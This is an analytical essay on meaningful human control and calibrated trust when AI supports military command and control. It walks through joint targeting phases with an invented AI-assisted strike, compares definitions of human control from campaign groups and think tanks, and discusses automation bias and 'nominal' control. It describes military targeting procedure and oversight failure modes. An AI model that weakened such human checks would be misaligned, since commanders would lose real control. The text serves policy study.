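# Meaningful Human Control and Calibrated Trust in Military Command and Control

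## How military command works and where AI enters it

Meaningful human control and calibrated trust are two standards for deciding when armed forces may use artificial intelligence (AI) to help direct their operations. Meaningful human control requires people to keep an informed and effective influence over what a system does. Calibrated trust means trusting a system as much as its performance on each task deserves, and no more. Both standards concern command and control (C2), which comprises the authority, people, procedures and systems that commanders use to direct forces. Most of C2 happens before anyone fires, while staffs read intelligence, make plans, choose targets and write orders, although much of the public debate about military AI concerns weapons that fire by themselves.

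### Command, control and mission command

Command and control are different kinds of work, though soldiers run the two words together. Command is the authority that an officer lawfully holds over subordinates by rank or assignment. It covers setting a purpose, deciding between courses of action and taking responsibility for the results. Under *ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's basic manual on the subject, only an individual can command, not a headquarters. A commander can delegate authority to a subordinate but remains responsible for what the subordinate does with it. Control is the regulation of forces so that they carry out the commander's purpose. It means monitoring where units are, coordinating them, passing information and correcting what has gone wrong.

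The Army regards command as more of an art and control as more of a science, because control deals largely with things a staff can measure, such as movement rates, supply consumption and the effects of weapons. Software is therefore a natural fit for control. But the Army also holds that effective command is impossible without control, so machines cannot take over control and leave command untouched. A commander bases her judgement on a picture of the battle put together by her staff and its systems, so software that sorts the reports also shapes that judgement.

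Most Western armies also try to limit how much a commander controls. Under mission command, the commander states the intended effect and subordinates choose how to achieve it. The idea goes back to Prussia, where Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, thought detailed plans lost their value once the main forces met. The German regulations of 1888 codified his approach as *Auftragstaktik*. The U.S. Army's reason for keeping it is that no single person is ever well enough informed to make every important decision in a battle, and the subordinate on the spot often understands the situation better. The main tool is the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state, which soldiers two levels down should be able to remember. General Sherman's letter to General Grant in April 1864 showed that he had understood Grant's intent. He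 was to keep one Confederate army too busy to send help elsewhere, and he could decide how to do it.

Commanders still exercise control under mission command. In an air assault, for example, they tightly control the flight and landing, which need precise timing, and then give subordinates more freedom in the ground fight. Mission command also depends on trust. Commanders come to trust subordinates by seeing them perform in uncertain situations, and subordinates come to trust commanders who back their sound decisions. It is less clear whether similar trust can develop between an officer and a program.

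### The decision cycle and the headquarters

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described combat as a contest between two decision cycles. In his account, each side observes the situation, orients itself, decides and acts, and the side that completes this cycle faster and more coherently gains the advantage. He considered orientation the most important step because it is where people interpret data through their training, experience, culture and analysis.

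*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* treats Boyd's cycle as a general model of military decisions and describes a possible use for AI at every step. In observation, programs filter and combine sensor feeds that now exceed what human operators can process. In orientation, they highlight correlations and suggest probable developments, but this may narrow the options a commander considers. Simulations and wargaming tools help with the decision. In action, uncrewed platforms and automated defences can respond faster than people. The uses also differ by level of command. A manoeuvre unit needs threats classified in real time, while a strategic headquarters looks for patterns that develop slowly in political, economic and military indicators.

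In a large headquarters the cycle is the work of many people. US joint staffs, which serve commanders with forces from more than one service, number their branches:

- J-1 handles personnel.
- J-2 handles intelligence.
- J-3 directs current and near-term operations.
- J-4 handles logistics.
- J-5 makes longer-range plans.
- J-6 runs communications.

A chief of staff coordinates the staff branches, and a military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement. The available edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-33*, since replaced by newer doctrine, describes a more bureaucratic decision cycle for the staff than Boyd's: determine what needs doing, write it into directives, carry it out and monitor the results. AI could be used in any of the staff branches. A fuel forecast in J-4 may matter as much to a campaign as an image classifier in J-2,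 though people worry about it less.

### One target, from sensor to strike

Concern about AI in military command centers on targeting, which has its own procedure. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides targeting into six phases, which staffs repeat and often overlap. An invented case shows how the phases work. A joint force has to fly supplies along a river valley that the enemy covers with missiles. The missiles are guided by a radar mounted on a truck, which moves most nights.

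In phase 1, the commander sets out objectives, targeting guidance and intent. The general wants the valley safe for transport aircraft for ten days. She makes air-defence radars her top priority, defines what counts as identifying one, lists the actions she authorises and names who may approve targets on her behalf. Her staff also choose a measure of success, such as three days without a radar signal from the valley. A language model could draft this guidance from her notes, but if it also supplied the purpose, it would be exercising command rather than control.

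In phase 2, target development and prioritisation, analysts break the enemy's air defence down into launchers, radars, command posts and power supplies, and work out which parts the others depend on. AI can detect and rank targets here. For example, an image-recognition program analyses drone video and marks a truck under some trees as a probable radar, with a score of 0.87. Another program links the image to a radio signal from the same spot, and AI ranks the truck third among forty candidates. The Joint Chiefs of Staff hold that a target's real importance depends on its relationship to other targets in the same system, so a ranking is a judgement about how the enemy fights, which can't be made from images of the truck alone. Analysts then build a target folder, colleagues vet it, and an authorised person validates the target. The analysts also check the no-strike list and find that it includes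 a clinic 300 metres from the trees.

Phase 3 is capabilities analysis, in which the staff compare the means available. AI can match a weapon to the target in this phase. For example, a program estimates the effect of a guided missile, rocket artillery and electronic jamming on the radar, along with the likely harm around it, and ranks a missile with a small warhead first. Specialists call the choice of weapon and fuse "weaponeering" and use a separate method to estimate collateral damage.

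The general decides in phase 4, called "commander's decision and force assignment". A coordination board briefs her, she or her delegate approves the prioritised list, and the air component receives the task. A computer program may draft the order.

By phase 5, mission planning and force execution, the truck has moved. The staff expected this and had listed the truck as an on-call target, meaning they planned the attack in advance but set no time for it. Crews now work through a shorter sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. At 03:10 a drone camera picks up a truck on a farm road. Software matches it to the folder and recommends the nearest armed aircraft. The duty officer, who has about four minutes before the truck reaches a village, approves, and the pilot fires. US doctrine calls for the same general rigour in such fast, "dynamic" targeting as in deliberate targeting,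 though the Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that the force may know these targets in less detail.

Phase 6 is combat assessment. Analysts compare images from before and after the strike and listen for the radar's signal. A program can make the first comparison of the images. The findings go into the next round of targeting.

Before the duty officer made the formal decision, programs had picked out the truck, placed it near the top of a list, proposed a weapon and named an aircraft. If the truck had in fact carried a well-drilling rig, the mistake would have occurred in phase 2. The ranking, the weapon match and the order would all have been based on that mistake, even though each was otherwise sound.

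Human staffs pass on errors in the same way, and generals don't redo all their analysts' work. But a general can ask an analyst why he mistook the truck for a radar. Whether she can get a similar explanation for software's mistakes depends on the technique it uses. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, contrast rule-based programs, whose reasoning people can follow, with neural networks, which cope better with incomplete data and unclear rules but are harder to explain. Finding a truck under trees is a task suited to neural networks, so errors in it are likely to be harder to explain.

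### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Every program in the story so far is an AI decision-support system, which is software that sorts information or recommends actions while a human formally decides. Instead of waiting for the duty officer, the force could launch a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds something to hit. Its operators would set it to attack any source of the radar's signal inside the valley before dawn. The munition is an autonomous weapon system, a weapon that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. People would still choose the valley, the signal and the hours, but they would make no decisions after launch, including whether to approve a particular strike.

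So the dividing line has little to do with how advanced the software is. A munition that homes on a known radar signal performs a simpler task than a program that ranks forty candidate targets by their importance to an air-defence network, yet only the munition counts as autonomous. Categories devised for weapons fit decision support badly for the same reason. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report, cited in DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026), sorted robotic weapons by the human's role in selecting targets and delivering force. A ranking program delivers no force, so it falls outside the scheme, although it may influence far more strikes than any single munition. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, sees a regulatory gap here, in the use of AI to develop targets.

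In practice, the line between a system's recommendation and an officer's decision can also blur. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* warns that junior leaders who grow confident in a system will tend to follow its recommendations without scrutiny, especially when time is short. An officer who approves every recommendation still formally makes the decision. Measuring how often this happens requires experiments.

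### What forces use now

Militaries already use decision support of this kind. The United States started Project Maven in 2017 to run image recognition over drone video. The project grew into Palantir's Maven Smart System, which puts detections, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly units on one display. Staff use it to carry a target from detection through approval to the unit that will strike. Ukraine's Delta is mainly a shared live map that combines drone video, satellite images and reports from troops, so that units at different levels have the same information. With both systems, people make the formal decision to attack. In 2025 the US Air Force paired people with AI in an exercise on what it called an "accelerated kill chain". DiNapoli reports that the stated aim was to measure how the machine could support the human decision-maker without replacing him.

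Training seems to have changed less than equipment. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026), issued in August, covers the same six phases as the 2018 manual over ten days, with separate lessons on weaponeering, collateral damage and dynamic targeting. None of its lesson titles or objectives mentions AI. Instructors may still teach it, since the course requires a secret clearance and the public outline may omit some material.

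### Two answers

Why should the officers who have to act on AI's output, or the citizens in whose name they act, accept its use in military command?

DiNapoli writes that AI may have a place in developing, selecting and engaging targets as long as humans keep meaningful control. People establish that control in various ways, at stages from a system's development to its use.

Balis and O'Neill argue that acceptance of AI depends on an appropriate level of trust among operators, commanders, political leaders and the public. That trust has to cover the AI's purpose, inputs, process and outputs, and the organisation that uses it.

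## What "human in the loop" and "meaningful human control" mean

When officials promise that people will stay in control of military AI, they usually say where a person stands in relation to a "loop", meaning a process of decision that a machine carries out at least in part. There are three positions:

- A human is in the loop if the system acts only after a human command.
- A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can override it.
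- A human is out of the loop if the system acts without human input.

The duty officer who approved the strike on the truck was in the loop. After launch, the operators of the loitering munition were on the loop if they still had a radio link and could call off the attack. Otherwise, they were out of the loop.

M. J. Pedelty used the phrase "human in the loop" in a 1965 review of AI for NASA, in which he sorted control systems by whether they included a human. Officials now use the phrase as shorthand for policy. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told senators that the forces had to move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop to decide fast enough. In 2024 Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said he no longer thought it possible to keep a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. DiNapoli, who collects these statements, wants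 the Pentagon to stop judging AI by whether a human is in the loop.

### Four objections to the loop

Whether a human is "in the loop" depends on which process the loop describes, and there is usually more than one to choose from. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a chosen speed and slows it when something ahead gets too close. A driver who switches it on, keeps steering and watches the road is in the loop if the process is driving the car, since she steers and decides when the cruise control goes on and off. Without her doing anything differently, she is on the loop if the process is managing speed and distance, because the software does that by itself while she stays ready to brake.

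The US Air Force has the same difficulty with the uncrewed jets it is developing to fly alongside crewed fighters. As Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall compared the pilot of the crewed aircraft to someone calling plays in football, which leaves unclear whether the pilot is in the loop for what each jet then does. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, has counted a person who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. DiNapoli expects such disputes to multiply as general-purpose AI takes over jobs that separate tools used to do. Naming the decision is a partial remedy, as in saying that the duty officer was in the loop for firing the missile but out of it for ranking the truck third.

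DiNapoli's next complaint is that the terms set no standard for what the person does, and naming the decision doesn't fix that. An officer who studies every recommendation and one who presses the button whenever a light comes on are both in the loop. The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price have listed nine roles that humans play in automated decisions, including correcting errors, slowing things down, taking the blame and preserving a job for a human. A person in any of these roles counts as a human in the loop. In the US Army's C-RAM, a gun that detects and shoots at incoming rockets, artillery and mortar rounds, an operator certifies the target but has very little time before the gun fires. Some critics consider operators with so little time to be out of the loop, whatever the official label.

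The phrase "human in the loop" also directs attention to the person at the controls and away from the people who designed, tested and bought the system. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. In the mode the crew were using, another station could take over the steering unilaterally. Control passed to another station by accident, and the crew lost track of who was steering. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame for the whole system.

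Finally, DiNapoli thinks the loop is a poor picture of how people and machines work together. It suggests one isolated decision, with a machine at the centre and a human somewhere around it. Military decisions pass through many people and programs, so he would rather speak of hybrid human-machine systems and ask how far people keep control of the whole. He adds that war is a human activity and that any description of it should start with the humans. This is partly a matter of emphasis, and DiNapoli still uses the loop himself when he later lists three ways for people to exercise control and describes two of them as roughly the human in the loop and the human on the loop. The terms are useful for describing how a force has arranged a system, but an arrangement that fits one of them isn't necessarily a good one.

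### From a campaign paper to the United Nations

The phrase "meaningful human control" was an attempt to supply the missing standard. It appears in *Killer Robots* (2013), a briefing by the British campaign group Article 36. The UK government had just assured Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Yet in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had described a drone that looks for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, and had said that letting the drone fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step. The ministry thought this could be entirely legal if the system properly assessed what the law of war requires.

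The campaigners pointed out that a human always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, however autonomous it is, so "human control" by itself rules out very little. They asked for meaningful control over each individual attack, with at least these elements:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners know the target area, the mission's objectives, the likely effects of the weapon and the reason why a particular object has come up as a target.
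- **Action.** A human operator starts the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

The list does not include a power to stop the attack once it has begun. Two months later, the government in effect replied. Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013) records a minister telling the Commons that a few defensive systems could run in automatic mode but that a person always set the parameters, which Article 36 had already called insufficient.

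In May 2014 governments met for the first time to discuss autonomous weapons, at an expert meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists Article 36 and Human Rights Watch among the campaign groups that took part. DiNapoli traces "meaningful human control" as an international principle to a paper that Article 36 wrote for this meeting, although the group had already been using the term for a year. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* (2014), the need for meaningful human control over targeting and attack decisions was the main point of common ground, and the chair reported that many delegations thought the notion could be useful.

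It probably helped that nobody had to define "meaningful". Article 36 (2015) insisted that meaningful control had to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard law clinic IHRC for delegates to the same treaty talks, describes fully autonomous weapons as weapons that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Under that description, banning the weapons is equivalent to requiring the control, so what a ban would prohibit depends on what counts as meaningful control. DiNapoli reports that states have still not agreed on a definition.

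### What four organisations require

Several organisations have proposed their own conditions for meaningful human control. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), whose members included Article 36 staff, read its list to the 2014 meeting and published it as *Technical statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control* (2014). DiNapoli also presents three other lists, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank; the International Committee of the Red Cross; and Article 36, in a later and longer version.

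| Organisation | What people must know | What people must do | What the weapon and its use must be like | Power to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRAC | Everything relevant about the target area, including changes since planning | Take an active mental part, with time to deliberate on the target, the need for the attack and the likely harm | No separate condition | Required: a means to suspend or abort the attack rapidly |
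| CNAS | Enough about the target, weapon and context to ensure that the action is lawful | Make informed, conscious decisions | Properly designed and tested, with trained operators | Not required |
| Article 36, later list | Accurate information on the intended outcome, the technology and the context | Judge and act in time, and answer for the result | Predictable, reliable and transparent | Required: a potential for timely intervention |
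| Red Cross | Enough about the weapon, its surroundings and how they interact | Supervise | Predictable, with limits on tasks, targets, place, time and movement | Required: an ability to intervene |

All four organisations want people to be well informed, but they emphasise different stages. ICRAC focuses on the attack itself and the thinking that goes into it. Taken literally, its demand for full awareness of the target area would rule out much ordinary artillery fire, since gun crews seldom see what they hit. A force could satisfy most of the CNAS conditions before launch, through testing, training and a careful decision to use the weapon. The Red Cross asks for limits in advance and supervision afterwards.

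The sharpest disagreement is over the power to intervene, which only CNAS leaves out. DiNapoli sides with CNAS. He thinks the requirement makes the standard unreasonably narrow and conflicts with what states already do, since at least 30 of them use defensive systems with some autonomy. Whether he is right about state practice depends on whether people must be able to stop each engagement or only shut the system down. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz of CNAS, whom he quotes, observe that the people supervising a fast defensive system may be too late to prevent a wrong engagement but can still shut the system down. ICRAC likewise noted in 2014 that people constantly monitor Phalanx, C-RAM and Mantis, which shoot down incoming munitions, and can shut them down rapidly. It said these systems may be acceptable for defence against military objects.

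These guns would therefore satisfy a rule that someone must be able to stop the gun, but not a rule that someone must be able to stop each shot. Nobody can call back a loitering munition that is out of radio contact, so a requirement that someone be able to intervene would forbid it. The CNAS conditions would allow it if its operators knew enough when they chose the area and hours in which it would operate.

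### Tracking and tracing

These lists don't explain why their conditions are the right ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, look for an explanation in the philosophy of moral responsibility. They see the whole debate as driven by the worry that a machine might kill someone wrongly and nobody could fairly be held responsible for it. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, calls such cases responsibility gaps and describes meaningful human control as the kind of control that prevents them.

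Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when a person is responsible for an ordinary action. The theory requires that the process that led to the action respond to reasons and that it be the person's own. A man whose agoraphobia stops him going out to help someone in the street fails the first requirement, because he sees the reason to help but can't act on it. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons but fails the second, because those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people act, and derive one condition for meaningful human control from each requirement.

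**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons depend on. A good record isn't enough, because the condition concerns what the system would do if things were different. Suppose a commander will not attack a place where children are present, and relies on a system to find out. Two statements must then hold:

1. If children were present, the system would report that they were.
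2. If children were not present, the system would not report that they were.

The system's behavior must also depend on the answer, so that an attack doesn't go ahead when the commander's reasons are against it. The philosophers illustrate the danger with a program that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves and huskies very accurately, but relied on the background because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Similarly, a program that had learned to identify radar trucks by the tree cover around them might work well for weeks and then mark a well-drilling rig in a wood as a radar truck.

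Tracking allows for systems that work with probabilities, but somebody has to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose and whose reasons count. The reasons can belong to designers, lawmakers, commanders or other humans. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the odd consequence that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, since it does what she wants, even though her reasons are bad. In their view, control makes her culpable but does not make the attack right. They also accept that two people may agree on every technical fact about a system and still disagree about whether it tracks the relevant reasons.

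**Tracing** requires the system's conduct to lead back to at least one person among those who design or use it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

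The same person must both understand the weapon and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but feel no responsibility for its use, because they assume that commanders will decide when to use it. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. The group has the necessary knowledge and sense of duty, but no individual has both, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control. The condition is meant to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm before it happens.

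Scholars disagree about whether meaningful human control requires a person to approve each attack shortly before it happens. Peter Asaro, a founder of ICRAC, thinks it does. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before they deploy an autonomous weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance in time and space, but they doubt that present procedures are enough, because requiring a commander to assess a weapon doesn't make her able to do it. She would have to judge, among much else, whether the weapon can comply with the law in the particular battlespace, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether her staff could switch it off in time.

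### A looser test, and control over the whole life of a system

DiNapoli proposes a much simpler test, under which human control of a system is generally meaningful if "a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes." He intends this as a baseline for AI throughout targeting, including programs that only nominate targets. He compares it to the "reasonable person" standard in negligence law, which is general enough to apply to very different situations.

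How much a person must understand depends on their job. Soldiers can fire a mortar without knowing Newtonian physics, but an army would hesitate to issue one whose makers didn't know how it worked. DiNapoli imagines an intelligence analyst who carefully words a request to an AI platform for ten priority targets. She seems to shape the result, but he considers her control an illusion if the platform's developers don't understand how it arrives at its lists, either because the design is opaque or because they have tested it too little. He accepts that understanding can come from testing alone, and points out that Kepler understood how the planets move long before Newton explained it. An opaque program can therefore meet his standard if its makers have tested it thoroughly enough.

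Shaping outcomes also doesn't mean deciding each one. A person overseeing a drone swarm can't follow every aircraft, but she can correct the swarm if she learns quickly what it has done. DiNapoli compares her to someone microwaving popcorn, who can't control individual kernels but can stop the oven when they start to burn. The comparison is less reassuring when the swarm is carrying out strikes.

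His test requires more than the loop terms do, but it shares some of the vagueness he objected to in them, because he doesn't say how much understanding or influence is enough. He cites with approval the argument that when C-RAM fires by itself, the engineers who wrote its software have made the targeting decision. By that reasoning, a well-tested weapon could be under human control with nobody watching it. The Red Cross has said it is unsure whether control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control when a weapon selects and attacks its targets. DiNapoli answers that control through design and testing, control by operators and control through oversight depend on one another, so that less of one requires more of the others, but he doesn't say how much more.

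Specialists in human-machine systems have worked out the idea of control over a system's whole life in more detail. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, draw on four years of NATO research. They warn of "nominal" human control, in which designers include a person mainly to satisfy a policy, and that person lacks the time, understanding or ability to affect what happens. Against this they set six dimensions of real control, each a matter of degree:

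- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
- ability to change the system's behaviour, either at the time or by setting limits in advance
- time to decide and act
- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system
- ability to predict what the system will do and how its surroundings will affect it

A NATO research group has turned these dimensions into sample requirements for engineers. One is that a trained person must have "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, decide and act. The brackets are the group's, and each project must replace the bracketed phrase with a figure and a way to test it.

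Boardman and McNeish accept that live supervision is sometimes impossible. An enemy may jam communications, there may be more systems than people can watch, or a weapon that defends a single point may have to react too quickly for a person to supervise it. People then have to control the system beforehand by deciding where and for how long it may operate, what it may do and when it must stop. They also have to foresee the moral and legal complications that a supervisor would otherwise handle on the spot. Human control begins long before a mission, with the choice of training data, legal review and realistic tests, and continues afterwards, when staff investigate failures and change the training. The UK's "sunrise" diagram, which it gave to UN experts, shows these points of contact between people and a weapon across six stages of the weapon's life, along with the regulations and standards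 around them.

van Diggelen (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, concludes that control is a property of many people and machines together over time. Inspectors can find a banned chemical in a shell, but they can't find the absence of meaningful human control by examining a weapon. For some weapons he would therefore restrict the setting, for example by keeping armed ground robots on open battlefields and out of towns.

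This approach realistically describes where control comes from, but it makes tracing harder. If dozens of people each contribute a little control, perhaps none of them both understands the system and feels answerable for it. Boardman and McNeish see a related risk when forces connect several systems, because people may control each one and still lose control of the combination.

### An officer with 20 seconds and a missile-defence crew

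Two invented cases show how much the tests differ. In the first, a program recommends a vehicle as a target. The officer on duty sees a still image, a map and a score of 0.91, and has 20 seconds to approve or reject the target. Nothing fires unless she approves. In the second, a crew operates an automatic gun that protects a ship against missiles. Before their watch, they set it to fire only during the next six hours, within a fixed range, at objects that come in lower and faster than any airliner. Within those limits, it fires without further approval. The crew watch and can switch it off, but missiles arrive too quickly for them to judge each one.

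The officer is in the loop and the crew are only on it, so she has tighter control by that measure, but the crew have tighter control by most of the other tests.

The officer meets two of the three requirements that Article 36 set in 2013, because she starts the attack by a positive act and her superiors can hold her to account. She falls short on the third, information, because her screen doesn't show why the program chose this vehicle or what the weapon will do to its surroundings. She falls short in the same way under Article 36's later list and the Red Cross conditions, even though she can stop the attack by refusing it. She also lacks the time to deliberate that ICRAC requires. CNAS requires a conscious and informed decision, and hers is conscious but can hardly be informed. She clearly has freedom of choice and a way to affect the outcome, which are among the NATO group's six dimensions,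 but little of the rest.

Tracking depends less on her than on whether the program would have passed over the vehicle if it had been a farm truck. If not, she would have to catch the mistake herself, and an image and a score give her little to go on. Tracing fails if the developers know that their program confuses farm trucks with launchers but leave the decision to her, while she accepts responsibility believing the program is reliable. By DiNapoli's test, she is close to the button-pusher he warns about, unless thorough testing of the program makes up for what she can't check.

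Whether 20 seconds is enough depends on what the officer still has to decide. Suppose analysts spent two days on the target, a lawyer reviewed it, the commander approved it, and the officer has seen the file, so she only has to check that nobody has walked into the area. She could then pass most of the tests, and perhaps even ICRAC's, if 20 seconds is long enough to notice what has changed.

The crew come closest to meeting the Red Cross conditions, which require supervision and the kind of limits the crew have set. They also meet the CNAS requirements if they are properly trained and the navy has tested the gun, and the intervention requirements if switching off the gun counts. Article 36's 2013 requirements are harder to apply because the crew's one positive act, turning the gun on, may lead to many attacks. Article 36 held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon makes several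 attacks that each need separate and timely consideration. Over open sea, where only a missile fits the limits, the attacks may not need such consideration. The crew fail ICRAC's conditions as written because they have no time to deliberate on each target. ICRAC accepts such guns, in effect as an exception, because their task is narrow, their surroundings are predictable and the risk to civilians is low.

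The gun meets the tracking condition if it would hold its fire for an airliner under the conditions in which the navy tested it. The officer who set the limits meets the tracing condition if she knows what the radar can mistake for a missile and accepts that she will have to answer for the result. The crew easily passes DiNapoli's test. But these verdicts hold only for the waters the crew had in mind. If the ship sails under a busy air route during the six hours, someone has to notice and set new limits. Boardman and McNeish count such rapid reassessment during an operation among the problems that still need work.

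## The argument that human control is no longer enough

An officer with 20 seconds to approve a target is in the loop, but she is unlikely to reassure anyone who worries about military AI. In June 2022 Balis and O'Neill argued that promising meaningful human control was "no longer an adequate response" to such worries. Armed forces had relied on the promise to win people's confidence, but AI was improving rapidly and spreading into every part of command. The argument rests on roughly six premises:

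1. AI will work throughout command and control, not only at the moment of a strike.
2. AI selects much of what commanders and their staffs see, so it shapes their decisions before they make them.
3. AI works faster than people can follow, already in some tasks and later in more.
4. People can't see how the most capable systems reach their outputs, and an explanation of an output may be untrue.
5. Once one side speeds up its decisions with AI, its rivals come under pressure to do the same.
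6. More human oversight of the technology won't prevent people from misusing it, by accident or on purpose.

Balis and O'Neill conclude that forces need an appropriate level of trust in AI. They would build it by rethinking what people contribute and how headquarters work, rather than by applying more control to the technology.

This argument is less radical than it may sound. Its proponents want a careful balance between trust and control, and they think too little trust in AI can do as much harm as too much. They want commanders to be sceptical of AI's outputs and able to challenge them, and they accept that human oversight may sometimes be the only protection against a biased or inscrutable system. They consider only narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and they set ethics and law aside as important but not their direct concern. Leaving out ethics and law limits what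 the argument can prove, because many people, including the campaign group Article 36, demand human control for ethical and legal reasons.

QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, helped produce the paper. Balis ran its work on training and mission rehearsal, while O'Neill was director of military sciences at RUSI, the London defence think tank that published the paper. The research built on an earlier QinetiQ report about trust, and QinetiQ (2022) announced it as "a new paper by RUSI and QinetiQ". Balis and O'Neill thank 22 people for interviews, including officers, academics and executives of defence software companies such as Palantir. They recommend that forces adopt more AI and rehearse with it more often, and QinetiQ may well gain if forces do so. Readers therefore have some reason to check the premises carefully, though the company's interest doesn't make any of them false.

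### Influence before the strike

It is plausible that AI will be used throughout command, since systems such as Maven already do much more than help with the strike itself. Some US legislators have begun to act on the same premise. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, House members added a provision to a defence bill that would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about the use of force. The provision explicitly covers operational planning, target development and weaponeering.

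Another proposal is closer to what Balis and O'Neill object to. In July 2026 three members of the House introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported that the bill aims to ensure that humans make the final decision when the US military uses lethal force. *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, says the bill concerns autonomous and AI-enabled weapon systems. A rule about the final decision does little to regulate the program that ranked the targets. Balis and O'Neill speak of an "obsession" with the final, lethal action, which they think hides how much AI will influence the rest of command.

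Balis and O'Neill also ask whether a person who decides to kill based on data that algorithms have mined, sifted and interpreted exercises more agency than if a machine made the whole decision. A program can determine what people think about without showing them what it has left out. The general who wants the river valley safe sees a truck ranked third among forty candidates, but not the vehicles the program discarded. They therefore call the distinction between supporting decisions and making them a "reassuring illusion".

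That goes too far, because a person who receives a recommendation can still refuse it, ask for more information or wait. Human staffs also filter what a commander sees, and Balis and O'Neill want them to, because a brigade headquarters doesn't need details about every soldier and couldn't cope with them. To check the program's filtering, analysts could examine a random sample of the vehicles it discarded, or a second team could make its own list from the raw video and compare it with the program's.

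Those checks are a form of human control, although they take place days before anyone approves a strike. AI's early influence shows that control at the moment of approval may come too late, but it doesn't show that forces can do without control. This influence is a strong objection to a politician who promises only that a human will always approve the strike, but a weaker one to Boardman and McNeish, who want people to control a system from the choice of its training data onwards.

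### Speed that the task requires and speed that commanders choose

Balis and O'Neill's best evidence that AI outpaces people comes from missile and cyber defence, where an effective response often has to be faster than an experienced operator can manage. They note that automatic missile defences do a limited job and undergo rigorous testing before use. They judge that the risk of firing late, or not at all, usually exceeds the risk of an occasional accident.

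They expect similar pressure in headquarters. A British Army brigadier told them that one brigade had cut the time for parts of its planning to a tenth when it tested automation on a deployment. They think human decision-makers will at some point be unable to keep up and will merely monitor decisions. But the brigade's experience can support a different conclusion, that commanders choose how to use the time automation saves. If a staff finishes ten hours of work in one, its commander can have it spend some of the other nine checking the work, or can choose to attack nine hours earlier.

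Three scholars at Italian universities have built an argument on this difference. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, share many of Balis and O'Neill's worries about decision support but want to extend meaningful human control rather than move beyond it. They adapt the Red Cross's conditions for autonomous weapons to programs that only advise. People must be in a position to do four things:

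- judge whether what the system claims to have detected is really there
- form a considered and well-informed view of its recommendations
- estimate the likely effects of acting on them
- filter its information and advice

The main purpose of human control is to have someone who can catch the system's mistakes. If that person has no real chance of catching them, Amoroso and colleagues see only a "procedural façade of control". They distinguish two ways people can end up without enough time, and give a scenario for each.

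In nuclear early warning, time is inherently short because a missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to reach its target. Amoroso and colleagues doubt supporters' hope that AI will give leaders more time to decide by reading the sensors faster. A system that does very well in tests may still raise a rare false alarm or make perceptual errors that no human would make, and its workings may be opaque. Since a mistake could start a nuclear war, people would have to check every alarm. As a hypothetical example, if the software saved three minutes and the extra checks took five, leaders would have two minutes less than before. Amoroso and colleagues offer no estimates, so they have shown only that the gain is uncertain.

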